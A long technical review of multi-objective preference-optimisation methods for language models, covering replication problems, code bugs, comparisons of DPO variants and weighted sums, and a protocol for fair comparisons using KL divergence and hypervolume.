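For the safety task, Zhou and colleagues compute margins from β times the log-ratio of the harmless model. This β has to be the value used to train that model, but the paper uses the same symbol for the second-stage β and reports fronts at both 0.1 and 0.5. If someone trained the harmless model at 0.1 and then used 0.5 for both βs in the second stage, every margin would be five times too large.

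A second-hand description of a method is a poor basis for re-running it. Chen and colleagues write that MODPO needs separate reward models for different weight configurations, and their overview of methods marks it as not letting users specify weights. Both statements are wrong, because the weight vector is an input to the loss and every weight vector uses the same margin models. A re-implementation that followed their account would do unnecessary training and overstate how much compute MODPO needs.

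### MO-ODPO on an open model

Lee and colleagues tried to include MO-ODPO in a comparison with their own method, MAESTRO. Both methods put the objective weights in the prompt. MO-ODPO trains on newly generated preference pairs, while MAESTRO trains with reinforcement learning and concentrates on the weights for which the model currently performs worst.

They found no MO-ODPO code that they could run in their setting. Gupta and colleagues had developed the method on PaLM 2, whose parameters are not public. Lee and colleagues therefore rewrote it for Llama 2 7B and trained it with LoRA. They kept the DPO loss, the way of building pairs, the prompt template and the rescaling of each reward to roughly 0 to 1. They also tuned it, choosing settings on validation data separate from their test data:

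- learning rates of $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$
- β of 0.01 and 0.1
- Dirichlet parameters of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for drawing the weights

The Pareto front stayed collapsed on BeaverTails, where the model gave similar answers whatever weights the prompt contained. This happened for the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness and for the one between humour and helpfulness. Training for up to four epochs improved the rewards slightly but did not spread the answers out.

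Lee and colleagues explain the collapse by how the training pairs are labelled. MO-ODPO records only which answer has the higher weighted score, so the weights can affect training only if they change the winner. For that to happen, the starting model must already produce pairs of answers in which each is better on a different objective. The rewards must also be on similar scales, or the more variable one decides nearly every label. Gupta and colleagues, who trained a larger model for longer and updated all its parameters, did get a spread-out front. Lee and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse to their own set-up rather than to MO-ODPO, and they leave the method out of their main results tables.

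This restraint is right, but their own data do not fit the explanation very well. They scored answers from the model before preference training and found that the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models ranked only 26% of pairs the same way. On the other 74%, some choice of weights would reverse the label, though the figure may include pairs of answers to different prompts, which MO-ODPO never compares. MAESTRO also started from Llama 2 7B, with the same LoRA configuration, and learned to follow the weights in one epoch, so a starting model that is hard to steer cannot be the whole reason.

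The scale of the rewards might explain the collapse. Rescaling by the highest and lowest values equalises the extremes, but not the typical differences. If two answers usually differ by 0.3 on helpfulness and by 0.05 in the other direction on harmlessness, the more helpful answer scores higher until the weight on harmlessness passes 0.86. Nine of the eleven weights between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1 therefore produce the same label. MAESTRO's policy trains on the weighted rewards themselves, so the size of a difference still affects its training. An error in the new code or too narrow a search over settings could also explain the collapse. Repeating the test with full fine-tuning, or with a larger open model, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

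### Bone Soups at its recommended setting

Lee and colleagues had a different problem with Bone Soups, a 2025 method that merges models trained with reinforcement learning. Unlike Rewarded Soups, it trains each model on a skewed mixture of all the rewards, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, and accounts for the skew when computing the merging coefficients.

The original paper suggests a share of 0.6 for the main objective. The front collapsed at this value in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so they used 0.7. They note that the original paper did not adequately describe this sensitivity.

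One possible cause is that merging models trained on similar mixtures amplifies the differences between them, including those due to chance. Suppose two models are trained on mixtures of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the merging coefficients must bring the average mixture to the weights the user asked for. Putting all the weight on the first objective then requires three times the first model minus twice the second, since $3\times0.6-2\times0.4=1$ and $3\times0.4-2\times0.6=0$. With mixtures of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the coefficients are 1.75 and −0.75. As the larger share approaches 0.5, the models become more alike and the coefficients grow in size.

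Lee and colleagues tested a reduced version of the method, so the collapse doesn't show that the original results were wrong. They left out a final extrapolation step because the released code tunes it on validation data that overlap with the training data. This was sensible for a clean comparison, but the missing step may matter more at 0.6 than at 0.7.

At a setting of 0.7, Bone Soups had a larger average hypervolume than Rewarded Soups across five seeds on BeaverTails, by 8% for harmlessness and helpfulness and by 26% for humour and helpfulness. A rival team therefore reproduced its advantage over simpler merging, but only away from the recommended setting.

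### A full replication study: FairDICE

To see what a dedicated replication can uncover, one has to look outside language models. FairDICE is a method for offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded behaviour without trying out new actions. It automatically weights several objectives and aims to balance them fairly. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, a student team at the University of Amsterdam, examined its claims one by one.

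FairDICE gives each recorded action a weight, then trains a model to imitate actions in proportion to their weights. The public code stored the weights as a column and the log-probabilities as a flat list. Multiplying them produced, without warning, a square table that paired every weight with every action.

Suppose a batch has two actions with weights of 1.6 and 0.4 and log-probabilities of −1 and −3. The weighted sum should be $1.6\times(-1)+0.4\times(-3)=-2.8$. The faulty code instead multiplies each weight by both log-probabilities and adds all four products, which gives −8, the same as giving both actions a weight of 2. The learned weights therefore had no effect, and the method became plain imitation of the data.

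The fault affected the experiments with continuous actions, such as simulated robots, but not the simpler ones with discrete actions. It produced no error message, and the trained models looked reasonable. The original paper reported consistent performance for values of a regularisation coefficient between 0.0001 and 1, but this apparent strength arose because the coefficient had no effect on the trained model in the faulty code.

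The original authors confirmed the error, said it was also in their unpublished code, and began revising the paper. Adema and colleagues had to recreate the baselines because the release did not include them. They also found an undocumented penalty term in the code. The original authors had not mentioned it because it seemed to make no difference, as one would expect when the part of the program it acts on does not affect the result.

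With the error fixed, the experiments largely supported the method's theoretical properties, and the method worked on a task with 100 objectives. But it was now very sensitive to the regularisation coefficient, and the experiments showed no pattern that would help users choose a value for a new task. This is a serious drawback because the method is meant for situations where users cannot test the trained model before using it.

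Adema and colleagues found the problem by comparing the released code with the paper line by line. Re-running the code would probably have reproduced the faulty results.

A re-implementation of the MODPO loss for two objectives could easily train each pair against the margins of every other pair in the batch, if it keeps the margins as a column. The printed loss avoids this fault because it multiplies the margin scores by the weights in a way that returns a flat list. A quick test is to swap the margins of two different pairs, which should normally change the average loss but leaves it exactly the same if the fault is present.

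### Released materials

The table lists what is available for repeating the main experiments. A dash means no known release or statement.

| Method | Code | Data | Trained models | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | Public, with scripts for safety and length | BeaverTails and QA-Feedback, both public | None listed in the README | No spread across seeds reported for the fronts |
| MO-ODPO | None that Lee and colleagues could run | HH-RLHF and Reddit TL;DR, both public | None; the PaLM 2 starting models are closed | – |
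| RACO | – | BeaverTails and Reddit summaries, both public | – | – |
| MGDA-Decoupled | – | UltraFeedback, public | – | One run per starting model |
| MOPO | Builds on public code, including MODPO's; no known release of its own | Assistant dialogues and Reddit summaries | – | – |
| Bone Soups | Public | – | – | Five in the re-run by Lee and colleagues |
| MAESTRO | – | HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and Reddit TL;DR, all public | – | Five |

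Many of these studies select or relabel pairs from public datasets, so having the original dataset is often not enough to repeat an experiment exactly. An exact re-run of MODPO's synthetic test would require the same 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, the same split and the same new labels. The missing seeds matter more for the central dispute. Without several runs per method, a second team that finds a smaller lead over DPO loss weighting cannot tell whether it has failed to reproduce the result or has only seen normal variation between runs.

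## Controlled comparisons with plain DPO and weighted sums

A controlled comparison changes only the algorithm, so it can show whether one method did worse than another because of its loss function or because of its data, its code or a badly chosen learning rate. Repeated runs can't show this, because they only measure how much one method's results vary. No known controlled comparison covers multi-objective DPO. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons of single-objective DPO variants and from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once and researchers have tested gradient methods against weighted sums.

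### Eight losses under one protocol

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with seven alternatives. In the main experiments, every model first learned to imitate the answers in UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and then trained on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. ORPO and ASFT normally combine these two stages and have no β. The researchers separated the stages and added a β so that they could tune all eight methods in the same way, over at least six values of β and four learning rates.

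Tuning could matter far more than the choice of loss. On summaries of Reddit posts, adding and tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 percentage points. When every method used its best settings, win rates on 500 posts ranged from 87.2% for ASFT to 92.6% for APO-Zero. DPO reached 91.2%, or seven fewer wins than APO-Zero.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that "after tuning, all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO", but their results show differences between the methods, with none consistently best. With Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, SimPO scored 21.5%, ORPO 20.9% and DPO 19.0%, with confidence intervals of about two points either way. With Mistral 7B on the same benchmark, SimPO scored 22.3% and IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, scored 15.9%. Those two intervals don't overlap, but IPO came first on AlpacaEval 2.

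The clearest difference is between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss such as DPO depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, while a pointwise loss raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's independently. On the 8B model, the four pairwise methods did better as a group than the four pointwise ones on every measure. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so the probability of a split this extreme by chance is 1/70, or 0.014. Results on a 3B model were mixed. DPO loss weighting, MODPO, RACO and MGDA-Decoupled all use the pairwise form, so this finding is no reason to prefer one of them to another.

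### Twenty losses and the correction for multiple tests

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Xiaoyi Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at 7,473 school maths problems in the GSM8K dataset, and the score was the share of 1,319 test problems answered correctly. This setup needs no judge, but it also includes no human preferences.

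ORPO had the highest average, 53.9%, compared with 49.8% for DPO. A test of this 4.1-point lead gave p = 0.013, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 1.3% of such experiments. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so ORPO's lead would have been significant if ORPO had been the only variant tested.

With 19 variants, the usual threshold of 0.05 is too lenient. If none of them differed from DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1-0.95^{19}$, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. The corrected threshold is 0.05/19, or about 0.0026, and ORPO's p-value is above it. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse.

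ORPO may still be better than DPO. Without the correction, the 95% interval for its lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. With this much variation between runs, ORPO would have needed a lead of more than six points to pass the corrected test. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point lead, which he equates with 0.8 standard deviations. The chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is about 20%, even before the correction. The sweep is therefore good evidence against very large gains from changing the loss, but weak evidence against gains of two or three points.

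The ranking also changed with the size of the model.

| Parameters | Before training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| 3 billion | 10.7% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 83.9% | 85.8% |

(The low scores at 3 billion come from a strict scoring rule that rejects answers in the wrong format. Under a more flexible rule, that model scored 62.9% before training.)

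SimPO went from worst of the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion, but its final lead over DPO was only 26 test problems. The lead also depends on the scoring rule, since under the flexible rule DPO scored 85.0% at 7 billion and SimPO 81.0%. Li attributes the change in ranking partly to format, because the larger SimPO model formatted its answers very reliably. The choice of algorithm hardly mattered outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the spread among five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but 0.5 points on MATH, a harder set of problems.

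### The fault that removed variation between seeds

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Runs with different seeds should go through the training examples in different orders and produce slightly different models. In Li's framework, PyTorch's DistributedSampler set the order using its own seed, which stays at 0 unless the program changes it. The framework never changed it.

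As a result, supervised and preference-training runs that were supposed to differ were almost always exact copies of one another. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. Nothing crashed, and anyone who saw only the standard deviation of zero could have concluded that DPO was extremely stable. Li fixed the fault and trained three new models, which scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. All three scored below the original result, which had come from one lucky ordering of the data.

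The fix did not resolve every problem. In the comparison of 20 losses, 12 methods still had byte-identical final training losses across all five seeds, although every method's accuracy varied. Li does not explain how accuracy could vary when the losses were identical. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points in that comparison but 0.61 in the repaired runs. If the smaller figure is closer to the true value, a lead like ORPO's would easily have passed the corrected threshold.

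In the repaired runs, all three models trained with IPO, a DPO variant, beat all three DPO models, by 3.2 points on average. Li's estimate of about one point for the effect of changing the loss function looks too low on this evidence.

### Equal settings are not equal tuning

Li used published default settings instead of tuning each variant, arguing that practitioners do the same. The core methods all used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO all used β = 0.1. But the same β has a much weaker effect in SimPO, because SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens while DPO sums them. SimPO's loss also subtracts a fixed target margin γ, set here to 0.5.

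With these values, SimPO's loss reaches the halfway point of the logistic function only when the preferred answer's average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the other's, which makes its tokens about 150 times as probable on average. Realistic pairs differ by far less, so SimPO must have given nearly every pair almost the same gradient weight, whether or not the model already ranked the answers correctly. The 11.5-point deficit may therefore be due more to the settings than to the loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who tuned every method, found SimPO among the best.

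Li doubts that tuning would change the overall conclusion, but the 43-point effect of β on ASFT is a reason to be less confident. A fixed configuration also favours whichever method it suits, and DPO's usual settings have been in use for longer than those of most other methods.

### Evidence that DPO can be improved

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2025) tested seven changes that earlier papers had made to DPO, one at a time and in combination. The starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a preference pair. Length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2 were 43.7% for tuned DPO, 48.4% for tuned SimPO and 51.7% for the combination of useful changes.

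These gaps are larger than the benchmark's sampling error of about 0.8 points. But part of the lead may come from tuning, since the new method had more settings to choose and Zhao and colleagues chose some of them by benchmark score. Training time also made a large difference. SimPO led DPO by 10.0 points after one pass through the data and by 4.8 after three passes and further tuning.

Much of the difference between DPO and SimPO was in answer length. Without the length adjustment, DPO scored 43.9% and SimPO 44.6%, and DPO's answers were about a quarter longer. Dividing each answer's log-ratio by its length was also the single change that improved DPO most. In multi-objective terms, the two methods seem to have balanced quality and brevity differently, and the adjusted score favours brevity.

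One of the changes, adding a constant margin to the DPO loss, resembles MODPO. It lowered the win rate by 0.7 points on average across two judges and two measures, and larger margins lowered it further. This isn't evidence against MODPO, because MODPO's margin varies from pair to pair according to how the other objectives score the answers, while a constant margin is the same for every pair and adds no information about the answers.

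*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons, with 17 algorithms and more than 3,500 training runs. Every algorithm had the same tuning budget of three settings with three values each. A larger language model then judged the best versions against the starting model on 200 prompts. DPO won 69% of comparisons on both Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, won 75% and 68%, and IPO won 69% and 51%.

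With 200 prompts, each win rate has a 95% interval of six or seven points either way, so DPO and GRPO are hard to tell apart, while IPO's deficit on the second dataset is probably real. The judge agreed with the correct preference only about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a true lead of 10 points would appear as a lead of 4, so the benchmark may hide differences between the methods. The benchmark's version of DPO collected new preferences during training, unlike the offline DPO behind most multi-objective methods. The Anthropic data contain two objectives, but Spangher and colleagues used a single reward for both, so the study does not show how any algorithm handles the conflict between them.

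A lack of clear winners among DPO variants doesn't mean that DPO is close to the best possible result. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the highest average reward that any method could reach at a given KL divergence. The optimal model multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and these factors average one over the reference model's answers. The largest possible gain in reward is therefore a covariance under the reference model:

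$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r,\;\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right).$$

This makes it possible to estimate the limit from the reference model's answers and their rewards, without any training. On Reddit summaries and BeaverTails, best-of-n came close to the limit, though it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the highest KL divergences. DPO and two reinforcement learning methods stayed well below it, even after extensive tuning. Some of DPO's shortfall may arise because it trains on preference pairs without using the reward model that scores it, but the reinforcement learning methods did use that model and also fell short. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used one reward at a time, but the formula holds for any reward, including a weighted sum, so multi-objective methods could have just as much room to improve.

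### Tuned weighted sums in multi-task learning

MGDA and CAGrad, the method RACO is based on, come from multi-task learning, which had a similar dispute several years earlier. By 2022 many papers had claimed that gradient methods of this kind beat a weighted sum of losses, but two re-examinations that year found little support for the claim.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained small networks to translate English into two languages at once. They traced the front of a weighted sum by training 54 models per language pair, one for each combination of nine weights and six learning rates. They also ran MGDA and four other specialised methods, tuning the learning rate for each. With French and Chinese, the results of every specialised method lay on the weighted-sum front. Most of these methods change the tasks'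 weights during training, but in most runs the weights hardly changed.

The results were different with Romanian, which had about 610,000 training examples compared with 41 million for French. On test data, weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best result for both languages, so there was no trade-off between them. The specialised methods ended up with nearly equal weights and did significantly worse.

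Xin and colleagues also show how the choice of learning rates can produce false gains. Papers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Shifting such a grid up or down produced a standard deviation in the best score six to seven times as large as changing the seed did. A new method can therefore appear to win consistently over many seeds because its three learning rates happened to suit it. Published results for the same method varied accordingly. On a benchmark of celebrity photographs, different papers reported average error rates for MGDA from 8.25% to 10.82%, a wider range than the differences between methods in Xin and colleagues' own tests.

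Weighted sums also leave more computation for other uses. Calculating a separate gradient for each task cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. With the same amount of computation, a network four times as deep improved results in both languages.

In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler baseline, the plain sum of the losses. With standard techniques against overfitting, this baseline matched the specialised methods on three image benchmarks and on simulated robot tasks. On the celebrity photographs, which involve 40 tasks, the specialised method PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch as the plain sum.

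Kurin and colleagues propose that the specialised methods work partly by training less thoroughly. MGDA stops wherever it can't improve every task at once, which includes many points where the total loss could still fall. Stopping there limits overfitting, as ending ordinary training early would. Consistent with this, they found that late in training the summed gradient remained largest under MGDA and one other method. They present the explanation as partial and do not rule out settings where a plain sum does worse.

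Kurin and colleagues found that equal loss weights were enough, but Xin and colleagues found that they could be a poor choice. On a street-scene benchmark in the second study, where one loss was about ten times the other, most of the best models used a weight below 0.2 for the larger loss.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), a theoretical reply to these experiments, analyses linear networks that are too small to fit all their tasks and proves that weighted sums cannot in general reach the whole Pareto front. The points they miss tend to be the balanced ones. This is consistent with the experiments, where the specialised methods found nothing better on the benchmarks tested, but it rules out the broader claim that tuning the weights is always enough. If the front has a dent, MGDA can stop at a point inside it, while gradient descent on a weighted sum will normally move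 away towards one side.

### Whether the results apply to preference losses

The multi-task evidence applies most directly to MGDA-Decoupled and RACO, which keep the ordinary DPO losses and change only how their gradients are combined. DPO is a form of supervised classification, and Xin and colleagues tested supervised learning. For an unrestricted language model, the Pareto front of DPO losses is convex, so a sweep over weights would cover all of it. The published experiments compared neither method with a weighted sum that had clearly been tuned as carefully, and this same weakness produced false gains in multi-task learning.

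Real language models can reach only a restricted set of policies, especially when training uses LoRA, so the theoretical argument does not rule out non-convex regions in the Pareto front. It is unknown whether any such regions would be large enough to matter for a pretrained model with billions of parameters.

Gradient methods can help with preference data only as they could in multi-task learning, through the way different examples share parameters. Translation tasks compete mainly for space in the network, and a larger network eases that competition. Preference objectives can also assign opposite labels to the same pair of answers, but no method can lower both losses on such a pair.

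Training length is a better reason for caution. The translation models trained for about 400,000 to 530,000 steps, long enough for a slower method to catch up, whereas preference training often stops after one or two passes through the data. But if the methods compared with a weighted sum help mainly by limiting overfitting, a larger β or stopping earlier might do the same for the weighted sum.

Xin and colleagues also mostly compared models by their training losses, whereas preference researchers usually have the model write new answers and score those. Two models can have identical DPO losses on a fixed set of pairs and still write different answers, because the pairs cover only a tiny share of what a model could write. Methods that tie on the losses may therefore differ on the rewards, although there is no obvious reason why the difference should favour the more complex method.

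The multi-task evidence is much weaker for MODPO, because MODPO is not a reweighting of DPO losses. Suppose one pair has reward gaps of 4 and −2 on two objectives, and another has gaps of 1 and −0.5. With equal weights, MODPO's targets are weighted reward gaps of 1 and 0.25. Weighting the DPO losses would require a weight of 0.71 on the first objective to match the first target and 0.52 to match the second. No single weight matches both, so even a perfect sweep over DPO loss weights can miss MODPO's solution.

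The comparisons of single-objective variants don't answer this question either. Most of those variants learn from the same labels in slightly different ways, so we would expect many to perform similarly. MODPO also uses numerical rewards for the other objectives, and none of the benchmark studies varied the accuracy or scale of such rewards.

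## How to design a fair comparison with a simpler algorithm

A multi-objective method is worth its extra complexity if it gives better trade-offs than a well-tuned weighted sum of DPO losses when both use the same labels and move the model equally far from its starting point. No known experiment has tested any of the methods this way. The protocol below uses MODPO as the example because MODPO's loss differs most from a weighted sum, but nearly all of the protocol also applies to RACO and MGDA-Decoupled.

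### Which baselines to run

The comparison should include loss weighting twice, once with equal weights and standard settings, and once with tuned weights, learning rate and β. Suppose the new method beats the untuned version by two points. If tuning also gains two points, the new loss is no better than tuned loss weighting, and a comparison without the tuned version would hide this. Vári-Kakas and colleagues ran only the equal-weight version, which they call a neutral baseline because their four datasets share the same prompts and no objective ranks above the others. That is a good reason to treat the objectives as equally important, but equal loss weights do not guarantee equal progress on the objectives.

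DPO on summed labels, DPO soups and prompting are baselines that take less compute. If DPO on summed labels does as well as the new method, keeping the objectives separate was unnecessary. DPO soups produce a whole front from two training runs, so a method that needs six should be clearly better. Prompting needs no training, because the objective weights go into the starting model's prompt. When Lee and colleagues tried this with a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, the answers barely changed. A model they had trained to follow weights on a different pair of objectives covered a range four to five times as wide. Recent instruction-tuned models may follow such prompts better than Llama 2, so this check is worth repeating for each starting model.

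Loss weighting is also easy to get wrong. HH-RLHF has nearly three times as many comparisons for helpfulness as for harmlessness. If a program pools the comparisons and averages the weighted losses over all pairs, "equal" weights give helpfulness 73% of the total weight. Averaging within each objective first prevents this. Vári-Kakas and colleagues do so by drawing a minibatch for every objective at each step and repeating examples from the smaller datasets.

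Even with a correct implementation, a weight of 0.7 means different things in the two methods, because MODPO averages reward gaps and loss weighting averages choice probabilities. The two models trained at 0.7 may therefore differ only because they are at different points on similar Pareto fronts. A fair comparison uses each method's whole front, with the same number of models on each.

### Labels, tuning and computation

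MODPO's margin can add information that isn't available to loss weighting. If both methods train on 8,000 pairs but the margin reward model was trained on 300,000 comparisons, MODPO uses nearly forty times as much data on that objective, which alone could explain better results. To rule this out, experimenters can train the margin reward model on the same 8,000 pairs, or use the reward model trained on 300,000 comparisons to label the pairs for loss weighting.

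Each method should get the same number of tuning runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues set a good example in their comparison of eight losses, where they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method, or 24 combinations. RACO has one more setting, the correction radius $c$, and trying three values of it would raise the total to 72. RACO should still get only 24 runs, drawn at random from the 72, because more runs give any method a better chance of a lucky result.

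Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged the scores of each method's three best configurations. On their 8B model, every pairwise loss still beat every pointwise loss on this average, so the result did not depend on one lucky configuration. Lee and colleagues similarly trained their method and its strongest rival at three learning rates. The fronts moved, but the ranking stayed the same.

A fair comparison also includes the GPU time spent training reward models. Zhou and colleagues leave it out of MODPO's GPU hours per model, reasoning that one margin model serves every weight vector. That makes sense for a front but not for a developer who wants a single model. On their safety task, a MODPO model takes 4.0 GPU hours. The margin model is itself a DPO model, and if it takes equally long, one intermediate trade-off takes 8 GPU hours with MODPO and 4 with loss weighting. For a front of six models,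 the two methods take equally long, because the margin model is also the endpoint with all the weight on harmlessness. Both need six runs, or 24 GPU hours, compared with 8 for DPO soups. With an explicit reward model as the margin, MODPO needs a seventh run.

These figures apply when each pair has both labels, so that one pass through the network can compute both losses. When the labels belong to different pairs, as in HH-RLHF, loss weighting must process both datasets and takes longer. RACO and MGDA-Decoupled need a separate backward pass for each objective, so experimenters should compare measured GPU hours instead of training steps.

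### Why equal β is not equal strength

Most papers give all methods the same β and treat their models as equally constrained, but the same β can take two methods very different distances from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and the first has a reward 4 higher on one objective and 2 lower on the other. With equal weights and β = 0.1, the loss-weighting optimum raises the first answer's probability from 50% to 88%, and the MODPO optimum raises it to 99.995%. The KL divergences are 0.33 and 0.69. (The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones.)

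Lowering β to about 0.02 would take loss weighting to the same place as MODPO on this pair. If the reward gaps were 1 and −0.5, however, the matching value would be about 0.087. No single conversion factor works for a whole dataset, so the KL divergence has to be measured. The usual estimate samples one or more answers from the trained model for each test prompt and averages the log-ratio:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)\big],\qquad y_i\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i).$$

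The answers must be sampled from the trained model, because averaging over the dataset's pairs would estimate a different quantity. Sampling must use the model's unaltered probabilities, without the lower temperature common in applications. For methods that replace their reference model during training, such as MOPO and SPO, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ here should be the original starting model.

Lee and colleagues show that if a single model used for all weights ignored them, each of two objectives would influence it half as strongly as in a single-objective run at the same β, so β would have to be halved to compensate. Lowering β in proportion to the number of objectives improved their fronts. But those runs also had a higher KL target, and Lee and colleagues note that this may explain part of the gain. A comparison at equal β cannot separate the effect of the KL target from that of the weakened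 objectives.

A better design trains each method at several values of β, plots reward against measured KL, and compares the methods at the same KL. If no run has exactly that KL, one can interpolate between the two nearest runs. This doesn't overstate either method's performance, because choosing between those two models at random for each prompt would achieve the interpolated reward with a KL no higher than the interpolated one.

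### Choosing checkpoints and testing the difference

Experimenters should choose checkpoints on different data from those they use to report results. Otherwise, the best of many noisy scores overstates how good the model is. Zhou and colleagues built their synthetic fronts from test scores, although they had also set aside 1,500 examples for development. A stricter procedure would use those examples to choose one checkpoint for each weight, then plot that checkpoint's test score whether or not it lies on the front.

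The plot should include dominated models as well. If a method trains six models and three are dominated, a user who picks a weight has an even chance of getting a dominated one, and a plot of the front alone would hide this. On Reddit summaries, Lee and colleagues found that many of their weight vectors gave dominated models. If the plot is too crowded to read exact scores, an appendix can list them. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the scores behind every point, including those of its DPO baseline.

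A significance test should compare the two methods with each other. Vári-Kakas and colleagues instead tested each method's gain over the starting model. A paired bootstrap tests the difference directly by drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping both methods' results for each drawn prompt, and recalculating the difference. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a confidence interval for the difference.

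It is worth calculating beforehand how small a difference a test can detect. A net win rate over 15,000 prompts, like those of Vári-Kakas and colleagues, has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The difference between two methods has a standard error of about 1.1 points if their results are independent, and about 0.8 if they are correlated at 0.5. MGDA-Decoupled leads equal weights by 0.7 points on instruction following, which is less than one standard error in either case.

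Measuring how much a result would change if someone trained the model again requires training with several seeds and checking that the seeds change the order of the training data. Resampling prompts does not measure this variation. Neither does the ± in *Beyond Compromise* (2026), a study of a method for balancing several preferences, because it is the standard deviation across test examples.

The formula for the standard deviation also matters when there are few seeds, because anyone who plans an experiment with too small a figure will run too few seeds. For DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, Li reports a standard deviation of 0.61 points over three runs, which comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by three. The usual estimate divides by two and gives 0.75. The gap is wider with two runs. Li reports 2.01 points for two DPO models with three billion parameters, which scored 16.45%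 and 12.43%, but the usual estimate is 2.84.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

The most common summary of a front is its hypervolume. With two objectives, each model's scores and a chosen reference point are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the area that these rectangles cover together. With three or more objectives, the area becomes a volume.

Suppose front A has models at (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1), front B has models at (2, 3.6) and (3.6, 2), and the reference point is (0, 0). From left to right, A covers strips of width 1 and height 4, width 2 and height 3, and width 1 and height 1, for a total area of 4 + 6 + 1 = 11. B covers strips of width 2 and height 3.6, and width 1.6 and height 2, for a total area of 7.2 + 3.2 = 10.4.

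If the reference point is (1, 1), A's two extreme models add no area, since each scores 1 on one objective. A's middle model covers 2 × 2 = 4. B covers 1 × 2.6 + 1.6 × 1 = 4.2 and is now ahead, although none of the models has changed.

| Reference point | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 11 | 10.4 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 5.89 | 5.85 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 4.2 |

The middle row follows the rule that Lee and colleagues use, which takes the lowest score on each objective across all methods and weights and subtracts 10% of the range. Here the lowest score is 1 and the range is 3, so the reference point is (0.7, 0.7) and A leads by 0.04. With a 5% margin, B would lead. The rule also lets an unrelated method affect the ranking. If a third method scored (0, 0), the reference point would move to (−0.4, −0.4) and A's lead over B would grow to 0.92. Experimenters should therefore fix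 the reference point before the main runs and report whether another reasonable choice would change the ranking.

Hypervolume also depends on the number of models. If a front is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), six evenly spaced models have a hypervolume of 0.40, measured from (0, 0), and eleven have 0.45. DPO soups can produce extra models with very little computation, so their hypervolume can grow without further training.

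Hypervolume also does not record which weights produced which model, so Lee and colleagues report the weighted reward averaged over the weight vectors a user requests. On Reddit summaries, the two measures ranked the methods differently. Panacea, which builds the weights into the network's adapter layers, had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods (0.79) but the highest average weighted reward (0.67). Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, had the highest hypervolume (1.48) but came third on weighted reward (0.60). They also report the gap between the best-served and worst-served weights, and warn that it can be small because a model ignores the weights. *Beyond Compromise* adds measures of how widely the front spreads and how well the model follows the requested weights. Experimenters need to name their main measure in advance so that they cannot later pick whichever favours their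 method.

For a comparison with loss weighting, a good main measure is the weighted reward a user would get by choosing the best model on the front. Let $\bar r_i$ be the average rewards of model $i$ and $W$ a set of weight vectors that users might have. The measure is

$$U=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w\in W}\max_i\,w^\top\bar r_i.$$

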